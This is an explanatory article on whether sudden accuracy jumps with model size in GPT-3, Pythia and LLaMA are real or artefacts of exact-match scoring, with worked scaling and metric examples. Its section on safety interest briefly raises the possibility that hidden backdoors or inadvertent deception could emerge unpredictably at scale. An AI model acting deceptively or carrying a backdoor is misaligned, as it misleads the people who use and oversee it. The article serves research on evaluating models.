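# Emergent abilities and model size: are the sharp accuracy jumps in Pythia and LLaMA models real?

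## What counts as an emergent ability and how it is measured

An emergent ability of large language models is one that smaller models lack and larger models have, and that nobody would have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The term caught on in 2022, after researchers had plotted test scores against model size and found that, on some tasks, models scored near zero or no better than guessing until a larger one did well. Researchers still dispute whether these jumps are changes in the models or by-products of how people score and compare them. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo gave the sceptical position its best-known label, "mirage", in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Much of the evidence comes from Pythia and LLaMA, two sets of models whose weights outside researchers can examine.

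### Loss, size and compute

A language model assigns a probability to every token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next in a text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numerical weights that produce these probabilities, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. A model's size usually means its number of parameters, written with M for million and B for billion. A model family is a set of models that share a design but differ in size.

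The pretraining loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the actual next token. Lower is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2.3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 10% for the right token. Researchers lean on this number because it behaves so regularly. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, given enough data, the loss L follows a power law in the parameter count N:

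L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Doubling the number of parameters, N, multiplies the loss by 0.95. For the paper's text collection, the formula gives a loss of about 2.87 for a model with 85 million parameters and 2.41 for one with 806 million. This nearly tenfold increase in size raises the typical probability of the right token from 5.7% to 8.9%, with no step in the curve.

Those two sizes are the Pythia models named 160M and 1B, so a model's stated size depends heavily on which parameters are counted. Kaplan and colleagues leave out the embeddings, the table of vectors that turns tokens into numbers. Loss seemed to depend on the number of layers as well as on size when they counted the embeddings, but models of different depths fell on a single line once they left them out. The number of remaining parameters is roughly 12 × layers × width², where width is the length of the vector that each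 layer passes to the next.

Training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, measured in arithmetic operations. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, which matches the formula.

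A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at a given training step, so researchers can follow an ability as it develops by testing a series of checkpoints. The seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the initial weights and sometimes the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seed produce somewhat different models.

### The addition scores that started the debate

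Loss is an average over all kinds of text. For a particular task, researchers usually report accuracy, the share of test items answered correctly, with no partial credit. A score is hard to interpret without the chance level, the accuracy that random guessing would give. Chance is 25% on a test with four options and practically zero when the model has to write out a number. Many of the tests use few-shot prompting, which puts some solved examples before the question without changing the model's weights.

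A much-cited example of an emergent ability is three-digit addition in OpenAI's GPT-3, which came in eight sizes from 125M to 175B parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) tested each size on 2,000 random problems, with fifty solved problems in the prompt, and accepted only exact answers. All six models up to 6.7B scored below 1%, while the 13B model scored 8.4% and the 175B model 80%. Memorisation does not explain the result, because OpenAI found only 17 of the 2,000 problems in the training text, and the wrong answers often came from a failure to carry the one. The prompt made a large difference, though. Without solved problems, the 6.7B, 13B and 175B models scored 0.25%, 1.4% and 34%.

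Plots of such results put model size on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications. This is sensible when sizes span a factor of 1,400, but it makes steady growth look abrupt. Suppose accuracy rose in proportion to the parameter count and reached 80% at 175B. Then the 13B model would score 5.9%, the 2.7B model 1.2% and the 125M model 0.06%. Each extra billion parameters would add the same 0.46 percentage points, but the plot would still show a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise.

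The scores come close to this hypothetical line at the top end. From 13B to 175B, size grows 13-fold and accuracy a little less than tenfold. Proportional growth does not explain the less conspicuous rise from 6.7B to 13B, where size doubles and accuracy rises ninefold. There is also no GPT-3 model between 13B and 175B, so the steepest segment on the plot is a straight line drawn between two points. When a score jumps, it helps to write down the ratio between the two model sizes next to the rise in the score.

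Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, argued that the addition scores are compatible with the smooth scaling of loss. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model can produce, so performance on it can change quickly while the average barely moves, much as daily weather varies more than seasonal averages do. They also described two other cases. DeepMind's Gopher models scored under 30% on MMLU, a four-option exam covering dozens of subjects, at every size below 6B, and reached 60% at 280B. In a set of Google models for writing programs, the share of attempts that solved a problem rose from 6% to 13% as size roughly doubled from 68B to 138B. This last rise is far milder than the others and belongs with them only if one judges abruptness by eye.

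### Sharpness and unpredictability

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models do not have it and larger ones do. They add that a scaling law fitted to small models would not have directly predicted it. Plotted against model size, performance stays near random up to a threshold and then climbs well above random.

The definition combines two claims, which Schaeffer and colleagues call sharpness and unpredictability. Sharpness means that performance rises steeply as model size increases. Researchers can test this by evaluating models between the size that fails and the size that succeeds, and by checking whether the rise stays steep under other metrics. Unpredictability means that the larger model's performance could not have been forecast from smaller models. To test this, researchers can use only the smaller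 models' results to predict the larger model's performance, and record the prediction before they see the actual result.

Whether an ability appears abruptly and whether its appearance could have been predicted are separate questions. Water freezes abruptly, but anyone with a thermometer can predict when it will freeze. A gradual rise in accuracy can still be hard to predict if the small models' scores give no hint of where it will begin. Fitting a smooth curve to the scores afterward shows that the rise was gradual, but not that anyone could have predicted it.

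In the Word in Context test, a model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing with one example in the prompt, even at 175B parameters. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause, and they proposed a model that reads text in both directions. Wei and colleagues recount that Google's PaLM later scored above chance at 540B without such a redesign. This is decent evidence that the ability was hard to predict, at least for GPT-3's developers. It is much weaker evidence that the ability appeared sharply, because the next smaller PaLM model had 62B parameters, almost nine times fewer.

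Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, trace the idea of emergence back through physics and note that some people use "emergent" for anything a model learns from next-token training without explicit instruction. They favour a stricter standard, from Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, under which an ability counts as emergent only if a compact internal mechanism explains it. An accuracy curve of any shape is not enough to meet that standard. The definition of Wei and colleagues remains the common one, and people usually mean it when they point to a jump.

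### Putting a number on abruptness

BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 tasks, included the first attempt to identify sudden jumps with a statistic rather than by eye. Its contributors rated tasks on "linearity", which is high when scores improve steadily with scale, and "breakthroughness", which is high when they improve suddenly. According to Berti and colleagues, detecting figures of speech, identifying chemical elements and a modified form of arithmetic all ranked high on breakthroughness. The contributors also noticed that the jumps disappeared when the scoring gave partial credit.

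Schaeffer and colleagues later used an emergence score aimed at the same pattern. As Berti and colleagues describe it, one lines up the models by size and computes

emergence score = (highest score − lowest score) / median change between neighbouring sizes

If four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the scores rise by 5, 10 and 70 points from one model to the next. Dividing the range, 85, by the median change, 10, gives an emergence score of 8.5. Schaeffer and colleagues set the threshold for emergence at 100. Berti and colleagues think this is too strict and would also accept values between 20 and 100.

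Most of the eight GPT-3 models fail at addition, so the median change in accuracy between sizes is only 0.25 points and the emergence score is about 320. Without the four smallest models, each of which gets less than 1% of the sums right, the score falls to about 11, even though the large models' results are the same. A family with many small models will therefore look more emergent than one without them. The formula also ignores how far apart the sizes are, so a rise between two models counts the same whether the larger is 2 or 13 times the size of the smaller. The score can rank curves within one family by how abrupt they look, but it contains no forecast, so it doesn't measure whether a jump was unpredictable.

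### A catalogue of thresholds

Wei and colleagues gathered cases from many earlier papers and listed the scale at which each ability appeared. People quote a later count of 137 emergent abilities, which The Decoder's *AI's most puzzling aspect has just been challenged* attributes to a Google researcher.

In the list by Wei and colleagues, an ability can count as present even when the model usually fails. They place GPT-3's three-digit arithmetic at 13B parameters, where it gets only 8% of additions right, because 8% is clearly above zero. The threshold depends on the model family as well as the task. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 first scored clearly above zero at 13B, whereas LaMDA, a Google model family, needed 68B. On MMLU, Chinchilla rose above chance at 70B and Gopher at 280B, though the two used similar amounts of training compute. PaLM at 62B beat chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks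 on which GPT-3 at 175B and LaMDA at 137B had not.

Wei and colleagues point out that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, and that better data or training can lower it. For example, fine-tuning on written instructions first seemed to help only models with 68B parameters or more, until another group got similar results from an 11B model of a different design. Wei and colleagues suggest treating emergence as a function of several correlated variables, including parameter count.

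### Why safety researchers took an interest

Developers often study a risk in small models because large ones are expensive and may not exist yet. This works only if the small models show some trace of the behaviour. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic warned that harmful abilities might appear at scale with no counterpart in smaller models, which would leave developers with nothing to test until the large model was already trained. They were also concerned that the predictable fall in loss helps companies justify spending on larger models, even though the specific abilities of those models remain uncertain.

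Wei and colleagues raised the same worry in discussing emergent risks, such as hidden backdoors, inadvertent deception and harmful content, but they did not claim to have seen these emerge. Most of their examples of measured harms are trends with scale, such as larger models repeating common falsehoods more often. They note that a risk deserves attention whether or not it fits the definition of emergence.

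For this purpose, unpredictability matters more than sharpness. A laboratory that knows roughly at what model size a steep rise in accuracy will come can prepare for it, which makes it easier to manage than a slow rise that nobody is looking for.

### The Pythia and LLaMA families

Attributing a jump to size is easiest when the models differ only in size, and Pythia comes closest to this. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70M to 12B parameters, on the Pile, a public collection of English text. They then repeated all eight on a version with near-duplicates removed. Every model saw about 300 billion tokens, and models trained on the same version of the text saw it in the same order. They released 154 checkpoints for each of the 16 models: one at the start, ten from the first 512 steps, and one after every thousand steps up to 143,000.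 Researchers can therefore study when in training an ability appears, as well as at what size. Biderman and colleagues found that, after about 65,000 steps, accuracy in models of 2.8B and above began to correlate with how often the relevant terms occurred in the training text, a link largely absent from the smaller models.

Meta's LLaMA models come in generations trained on different data. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) describes the original four sizes, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a later set. Both papers give total parameter counts, so the non-embedding counts in the table below are estimates from the models' published dimensions. The token count for the two smaller Llama 3 models is the rounded figure that *AdditiveLLM* (2025) gives for the generation.

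| Model | Layers | Width | Non-embedding parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 6 | 512 | 19M | 0.3 trillion |
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 768 | 85M | 0.3 trillion |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 302M | 0.3 trillion |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 806M | 0.3 trillion |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 1.2B | 0.3 trillion |
| Pythia 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 2.5B | 0.3 trillion |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 6.4B | 0.3 trillion |
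| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5,120 | 11.3B | 0.3 trillion |
| LLaMA 7B | 32 | 4,096 | about 6.4B | 1.0 trillion |
| LLaMA 13B | 40 | 5,120 | about 12.6B | 1.0 trillion |
| LLaMA 33B | 60 | 6,656 | about 32B | 1.4 trillion |
| LLaMA 65B | 80 | 8,192 | about 64B | 1.4 trillion |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 4,096 | about 7.0B | about 15 trillion |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 8,192 | about 68B | about 15 trillion |
| Llama 3 405B | 126 | 16,384 | about 402B | 15.6 trillion |

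Even the Pythia models differ in more than size. Several of their jumps, including those on copying tasks, fall between 160M and 1B, where the models' shape also changes. The 410M model has 24 layers, while the 1B model has 16, each twice as wide and with half as many attention heads (the components that draw on earlier tokens). Kaplan and colleagues found that shape has little effect on loss, but that may not hold for performance on a single task. Wei and colleagues point out that a problem requiring many steps in sequence may need a minimum number of layers. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, also varies with model size.

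The Pythia suite now extends down to 14M parameters, a size that *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (2024) includes in its tests. Adding such small models lengthens the flat part of any plot of accuracy against model size. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) leaves out the 2.8B model because its checkpoints may not match the recorded order of the training data.

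Training the Pythia models from 160M to 1B parameters took about 1.5 × 10²⁰ to 1.5 × 10²¹ operations. Pythia's largest model took only 2 × 10²², while nearly every threshold that Wei and colleagues list is above 10²². A jump within Pythia therefore usually occurs on a much easier task than the well-known examples of emergence. This is convenient for experiments, but it is also a reason for caution when applying the results to larger models.

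Parameter count can be a very misleading measure of scale for LLaMA models. Pythia 6.9B, LLaMA 7B and Llama 3 8B have the same number of layers and the same width, but Llama 3 8B was trained on about fifty times as many tokens as Pythia 6.9B. Llama 3 8B also took more compute to train than LLaMA 65B, if compute is estimated as six times parameters times tokens. In the original LLaMA generation, the 33B and 65B models were trained on 40% more text than the 7B and 13B models, so a rise in accuracy between 13B and 33B mixes the effects of size and data.

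The original LLaMA models also start well above the range where Pythia jumps. Llama 3.2 later added a 1B model, but it is a poor substitute for the missing small sizes. *AdditiveLLM* notes that Meta used outputs from the 8B and 70B models to pretrain the 1B model, so its scores partly reflect what those larger models had learned. Size is harder to define for Llama 4. According to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), Scout has 109B parameters in total and Maverick has 400B, but each uses only 17B per token. Maverick was trained on fewer tokens, about 22 trillion compared with Scout's 40 trillion.

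## Rescoring the same outputs with a continuous metric

The quickest way to check whether a jump is real is to rescore the same answers with a different metric. Schaeffer and colleagues built their case on this check, arguing that a model family can improve steadily on a task while its accuracy stays near zero and then rises sharply, because accuracy gives no credit for nearly correct answers. The jump would then come from the metric rather than from an abrupt change in the models.

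### From a smooth loss to a sharp score

The argument starts from a scaling law. Suppose the loss per token on a task's correct answers falls as a power law in the number of parameters N:

loss(N) = (N / c)^α, where c is positive and α is negative

Since loss is a negative log probability, the exponential gives back the probability of the correct token:

p(N) = exp(−loss(N))

As N grows, the loss falls towards zero and p rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose the answer is L tokens long and the scorer accepts only an exact match. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, then

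exact-match accuracy ≈ p^L

Schaeffer and colleagues compare this with the token edit distance, which is the smallest number of tokens that one would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. This is roughly the number of wrong tokens:

token edit distance ≈ L × (1 − p)

Edit distance changes linearly with p, while accuracy changes as a power of p. The table shows both metrics for 5-token answers and only accuracy for 20-token answers.

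| p | Loss per token | Expected wrong tokens out of 5 | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 2.5 | 0.03 | 0.000001 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 1.5 | 0.17 | 0.0008 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.86 | 0.54 |

Raising the per-token accuracy p from 0.5 to 0.7 removes, on average, one wrong token out of five, and so does raising it from 0.7 to 0.9. But exact match on five tokens rises by 14 percentage points with the first improvement and 42 with the second. With 20 tokens, a plot would show two models at zero, one at 12% and one at 54%, which most people would call a jump.

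Plotting accuracy on a logarithmic axis removes the effect. The logarithm of p^L is L × log p, which is −L times the loss, so the curve can bend sharply only where the loss curve does.

Schaeffer and colleagues use the power law only as an illustration, and any smooth fall in loss would do if it were fast enough. The exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found for average loss, 0.076, is far too small to produce a jump. At that rate, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 would take about 6,000 times as many parameters. Accuracy can shoot up between neighbouring model sizes only if loss on the task falls much faster than average loss. The argument depends on a smooth scaling law for the task itself, which smooth pretraining loss doesn't guarantee. Lecture slides from Stanford University (2026) raise a similar concern, that the argument depends on an underlying scaling law.

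According to Schaeffer and colleagues, a small test set can also make the rise look sharper, because weaker models may get no answers right on it. So can having few large models in a family, because the steep part of the curve then has hardly any points.

### Where independence fails

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false and that a model's error rate also varies across the answer. They keep the formula because its curves resemble the published ones. Whether the formula's predictions are too high or too low matters when assessing a particular jump.

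Items usually differ in difficulty. Suppose a model gets every token right on half of the items and only 40% of tokens right on the other half. Its average p is 0.7, so the formula predicts an accuracy of 17% on five-token answers. The actual accuracy would be about 51%, nearly all of it from the easy half. In the extreme case, where every answer is either entirely right or entirely wrong, accuracy equals p for any answer length L. Arithmetic errors cluster somewhat in this way, because a missed carry can spoil several digits at once and because the model has to continue from any wrong digit it has already written.

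The chance of getting a digit right also varies by position within an answer, and this pushes accuracy the other way. If a model gets each of three digits right 99% of the time and each of the other two right 50% of the time, its average p is 0.79. The formula predicts 32% accuracy, but multiplying the five probabilities gives 24%.

Anyone with the models' outputs can check this by comparing the measured accuracy with p^L, computed from the measured p. If accuracy is far above p^L, answers tend to be right or wrong as a whole, and answer length explains less of the jump than the formula implies.

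The formula for edit distance is also rough. If the correct answer is 12345 and the model writes 23451, every digit is in the wrong place, but moving the 1 to the front takes only two edits.

### GPT-3's arithmetic, rescored

To test the argument, Schaeffer and colleagues used the four GPT-3 models then available through OpenAI's API, with 350M, 1.3B, 6.7B and 175B parameters. The models multiplied two two-digit numbers and added two four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the prompt. When the answer had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy showed the familiar jump. When they scored the same answers by edit distance, performance improved steadily with size.

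They had also predicted that as answers got longer, accuracy would fall roughly geometrically and edit distance would grow roughly in proportion to length. Both predictions held. On larger test sets, the small models that had appeared to score zero had small positive scores.

The length result is the most persuasive part of this experiment because the formula predicted the pattern before anyone looked at the data. The smoothness result is weaker because it rests on four models, with a 26-fold gap in size between the two largest, and almost any four rising points look smooth. Edit distance also improves when a model learns only to reply with a number of the right length or to get the leading digit roughly right, and neither requires being able to add.

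### Two metrics behind most of the claims

Schaeffer and colleagues then used BIG-bench to examine many tasks and model families at once. They reasoned that a truly emergent ability should appear suddenly under every reasonable metric, whereas jumps caused by the choice of metric should occur mostly under a few metrics.

They found clustering. Of the 39 metrics that BIG-bench tasks prefer, at most five produced a high emergence score for any combination of task and model family. That score only flags suspicious curves, so they also used a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei, the first author of the paper that defined the term, had labelled by hand. The abilities on the list appeared under four metrics, and two of these accounted for more than 92% of the cases:

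- Exact string match gives 1 if the output is identical to the correct answer and 0 otherwise.
- Multiple choice grade gives 1 if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise.

The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-bench scores use these two metrics. If that share were nine out of ten, about nine out of ten jumps would occur under these metrics even if the choice of metric had no effect. Schaeffer and colleagues partly address this by noting that BIG-bench often scores one task with several metrics, and that the other metrics show no jumps.

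They also warn about sheer numbers. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, a person looking for jumps will find some by luck. (They put the number of combinations at about a million, but their own figures multiply to 88,000.)

A cleaner test holds the task and the models fixed and changes only the metric. Schaeffer and colleagues ran it on Google's LaMDA models, whose outputs BIG-bench makes available. They took tasks on which LaMDA jumped under multiple choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score, a measure that meteorologists devised for probability forecasts:

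Brier score = Σ (pₖ − yₖ)²

The sum runs over the answer options, where pₖ is the probability the model gives to option k, and yₖ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. A perfect score is 0. With two options, people often use (1 − p)², where p is the probability of the correct option. This value is half of the full sum. The score is strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected result only by stating the true probabilities.

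Suppose four models of increasing size assign probabilities of 0.45, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.55 to the correct answer on a two-option question. Their multiple choice grades are 0, 0, 1 and 1. Their Brier scores, in the short form, are 0.30, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.20, with no sharp drop between the second model and the third.

LaMDA's jumps disappeared under the Brier score. This is better evidence than the 92% figure because the tasks and models stayed the same, but it covers only one model family and the tasks on which that family showed a jump. The Brier score also depends on how the model spreads probability over the wrong options, which can hide a change in the probability of the right one.

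### Making jumps on purpose

Researchers had not reported sudden abilities in image models, so Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create some by choosing suitable metrics. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it, on small photographs. The average error of the rebuilt images fell smoothly as the networks grew. Schaeffer and colleagues then measured the share of images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, and for some cutoffs this share stayed near zero and then rose sharply.

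They did something similar with classification. Transformers got gradually better at recognising single handwritten characters from many alphabets as model size increased. A jump appeared when success required classifying several characters in a row correctly. A third experiment, with an older type of network and handwritten digits, gave the same result.

These experiments prove that a metric can create a jump where the underlying performance has none, but they don't show how often this happened in the published language-model cases. Schaeffer and colleagues called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities in their May 2023 preprint, but possibly responsible for only some of them in the final version. In both versions, they deny claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

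### Copying in Pythia takes only one token

Answer length cannot explain a jump on a task whose answer is a single token, because p^L is then just p. Some of Pythia's clearest jumps are on such tasks. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can copy from their prompt. Each prompt consisted of a pattern of ten random tokens, a target token, ten unrelated tokens, and the pattern again. The correct next token was the target. Since the tokens were random, no model could have memorised the sequence in training. A harder version inserted ten extra random tokens into the pattern, different ones each time the pattern appeared.

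They gave every model 1,000 prompts and counted an answer as correct if the target was the model's most probable next token. The table shows the results for Pythia and a margin, explained below, derived from the copying scores.

| Pythia model | Copying accuracy | Implied average margin | Accuracy on the harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3.0% | −1.88 | 1.1% |
| 31M | 1.6% | −2.14 | 0.9% |
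| 70M | 4.8% | −1.66 | 0.2% |
| 160M | 51.8% | 0.05 | 8.7% |
| 410M | 99.3% | 2.46 | 45.2% |
| 1B | 98.6% | 2.20 | 55.6% |
| 1.4B | 98.7% | 2.23 | 61.9% |
| 2.8B | 99.7% | 2.75 | 76.1% |
| 6.9B | 99.8% | 2.88 | 58.9% |
| 12B | 99.9% | 3.09 | 70.7% |

Copying accuracy in the Pythia models rises from 5% at 70M parameters to 99% at 410M. The LLaMA models in the same study, with 1B to 8B parameters, all copy almost perfectly, so they show no jump to rescore.

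The remaining possible source of distortion is the step from probabilities to the single most probable token. The margin is the log probability of the target minus that of the most probable other token. On a single prompt, the score changes from 0 to 1 when the margin becomes positive. A target with a probability of only 5% ranks first if every other token has less.

Over many prompts, accuracy is the share with a positive margin. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes such scores in general as the probability that a continuous quantity exceeds a threshold. As models improve, accuracy climbs gradually if the margins are widely spread, because the prompts cross zero one after another, but it still looks like a step if the margins are nearly equal and most prompts cross together. Random-token prompts built from one template are probably more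 alike than exam questions, so similar margins could explain part of the copying jump.

The published accuracies allow a rough test. Suppose that, at every model size, the margins follow a bell curve with the same spread. Each accuracy then corresponds to an average margin, measured in standard deviations. About 2% correct corresponds to −2, 50% to 0 and 98% to +2. The table lists these values for the copying task. In the simplest example in *From Approximation to Emergence*, the underlying quantity rises in proportion to the logarithm of model size, so that every doubling brings the same gain. The copying scores don't fit that pattern:

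- From 14M to 70M, a fivefold increase in size, the average margin gains 0.2.
- From 70M to 410M, a sixfold increase, it gains 4.1.
- From 410M to 12B, a 29-fold increase, it gains 0.6.

Undoing the most-probable-token step therefore leaves the change concentrated in the same place. The estimate is crude, because the spread of the margins may change with model size and because scores of 2% or 99.9% are little guide to the average prompt. Still, if the margin improved steadily, the spread would have to change quite a lot to produce these scores. The scoring rule also doesn't turn every improvement into a sharp jump. On the harder version of the task, which has the same rule and also requires only one token, accuracy takes five steps in model size to rise from near zero to 76%, and then it drops.

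Log probabilities at each model size would settle the matter more directly. Niu and colleagues plot them for the 12B model during training. The log probability of the target fell for a while, then jumped between steps 512 and 1,000, which is also when accuracy first became noticeable. The jump therefore appears in the continuous metric too, but it is over training time rather than model size, and no checkpoint exists between those two steps.

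Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed individual prompts through the training of Pythia models with up to 410M parameters. On a copying prompt, the probability of the correct token stayed very small, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. This rise came at different steps for different prompts, so an average over prompts would rise more gradually than the curve for any one prompt. However, they plotted probability rather than log probability, and this can hide early progress. If the log probability climbs from −10 to −5, the probability goes from 0.005% to 0.7%, which looks flat on such a plot.

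The 12B model's log probability fell early on, plausibly because the model was learning which tokens are common in ordinary text and so gave less probability to the odd ones in these prompts. If so, the log probability of the target is an imperfect measure of the ability to copy, because it also depends on what the model has learned about text in general.

Subtracting one score from another can separate the benefit a model gets from extra context from its general competence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes an established example, the in-context learning score, which is the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th. For copying, one could take the log probability of the target and subtract its log probability after replacing the first copy of the pattern and target with unrelated tokens. Anyone can compute this for all ten Pythia sizes.

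### The case against rescoring

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a reply to the sceptics, Wei accepts that some jumps become smooth under another metric, but thinks exact match is often the right thing to measure. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit doesn't help measure whether the model can add, and any rule for how much to give would be arbitrary.

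Accuracy is still worth reporting, but a jump in accuracy doesn't show that the model changed abruptly. If a job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 0.6% of such jobs, one with 99% finishes 37%, and one with 99.9% finishes 90%. The difference between the first model and the last is enormous for a user, or for someone worried about misuse, even if reliability per step improved smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues grant that the best metric may depend on human preferences, and say they know of no studies on whether people's judgments of quality have thresholds.

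Another objection is that researchers can always find a smooth metric after seeing the scores, because stretching the vertical axis can turn any rising curve into a straight line. Smoothness under a metric chosen this way is therefore weak evidence of gradual improvement. The remedy is to choose the metric beforehand and to prefer one with an independent justification, such as log probability, which is the quantity that training improves. The same standard applies to people who claim emergence, since they can search through dozens of metrics for one that shows a sharp jump.

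Wei thinks a smooth substitute metric becomes very valuable when it predicts the score people care about. Wei and colleagues had already seen cross-entropy loss improve in small models whose accuracy was still at chance, but they could not use this to forecast when accuracy would rise. In Quanta Magazine (2024), the computer scientist Tianshi Li argues that Schaeffer and colleagues don't explain how to tell in advance which metrics will improve abruptly, or when, so the abilities are "still unpredictable". Wei thinks the abilities would remain unpredictable even if models at very closely spaced sizes showed a smooth rise.

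These objections succeed against the stronger claim that rescoring makes abilities predictable. Schaeffer and colleagues call the rescored curves predictable, but they did not use the three smaller GPT-3 models to predict the largest one's performance, so their evidence is mainly about whether the jumps are sharp.

The most damaging reply is that scores on some tasks jump even when the metric gives partial credit. Wei's main example is a BIG-bench task on transliterating into the International Phonetic Alphabet, where the cross-entropy has a large kink that breaks the earlier trend. Wei also shows several partial-credit metrics rising sharply at the same model size.

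Partial credit alone doesn't make a metric smooth, though. BLEU, a common score for translations, counts sequences of up to four words that match a reference text. In the usual form of BLEU, a perfect three-word answer scores zero because it contains no four-word sequence. Schaeffer and colleagues simulated BLEU and ROUGE-L-Sum, a similar score for summaries, and found that both fall steeply when the error rate per token rises only slightly. A jump under metrics like these is therefore compatible with their account.

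That answer does not explain the kink in cross-entropy, because it depends on the loss falling smoothly, and on this task it didn't. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some abilities may really appear abruptly while others only seem to because of the metric. They discuss a proposal by Caballero and colleagues that performance follows one power law up to a break and another beyond it. A survey by Barez and colleagues similarly concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases, but that researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous metrics and in the loss on single examples during training.

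On the tasks in Wei's last group of examples, performance gets worse over several model sizes and then rises sharply. If p rises steadily with size, p^L must rise too, so the exponent cannot produce this U-shaped curve. Either the probability of the correct answer falls for a while, or the probability of a wrong answer rises faster.

### How to choose and report a metric

For someone with a jump in front of them, the following procedure uses the strengths of rescoring and avoids most of its traps.

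1. **Write down the scoring rule.** Count how many tokens the model must get right for a success. If the answer is a single token, its length cannot be the explanation, and only the most-probable-token step or the choice among options remains.
2. **Choose the continuous metric before computing it for any model.** Log probability per token suits tasks with one known answer, and the Brier score suits tasks with a fixed set of options. Edit distance is a fallback for models that return only text. BLEU and ROUGE are poor choices because they are sharp themselves.
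3. **Rescore the same prompts and the same models.** If the prompt or the test items change along with the metric, nobody can tell which change removed the jump. Log probabilities require the weights, or an interface that returns probabilities.
4. **Subtract a baseline.** Compute the score again after removing the information that the task depends on, such as the first copy of the pattern in a copying prompt. Use the difference, so that general progress in modelling text doesn't pass for progress on the task.
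5. **Look at single prompts before averaging.** A few prompts with a log probability of −20 can dominate a mean, so give the median as well. *From Approximation to Emergence* also recommends separating easy items from hard ones and varying the prompts.
6. **Check whether the continuous score accounts for the accuracy.** For longer answers, compare p^L with the measured exact match. For one-token answers, plot the distribution of margins at each size and see whether it moves steadily past zero. If it does, the scoring rule explains the sharpness. If the continuous score itself turns steeply at the same model size, the scoring rule is not the cause.
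7. **Publish accuracy and the continuous score side by side for every size.** State the number of test items and list every other metric tried. Do not count agreement between two scores as independent confirmation if both come from the same probabilities. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, withdrew a claimed link between comprehension and production in language models for this reason, after finding that the log probability of the correct token explained most of the variation in both scores.

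## Measuring success rates close to zero

A model can score zero on a test even if its true success rate is above zero. For example, a model that succeeds 1 time in 1,000 will score zero on a 100-item test about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). A model ten times better will still score zero about 37% of the time. Several models in a family can therefore improve a great deal while their scores stay at zero, and the first nonzero score then looks like a jump. Measuring exact-match accuracy more finely addresses this problem without changing the metric.

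### What a zero rules out

A model with success rate p fails n independent items in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with n failures and no success:

95% upper bound ≈ 3/n

Medical researchers use the same rule when a drug trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30, and warns that observing no cases of a side effect doesn't prove that the drug doesn't cause it.

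Some of Pythia's lowest scores come from a task that Niu and colleagues call Word Index. The prompt shows lists of four random words, each followed by one word from that list, always from the same position. The model has to pick the word in that position from a new list. Each score in the table comes from 1,000 prompts.

| Position of the word | 14M | 31M | 70M | 160M | 410M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
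| First | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 21.4% | 61.9% |
| Second | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 2.8% | 12.8% |
| Third | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 23.3% |
| Fourth | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.2% | 62.6% |

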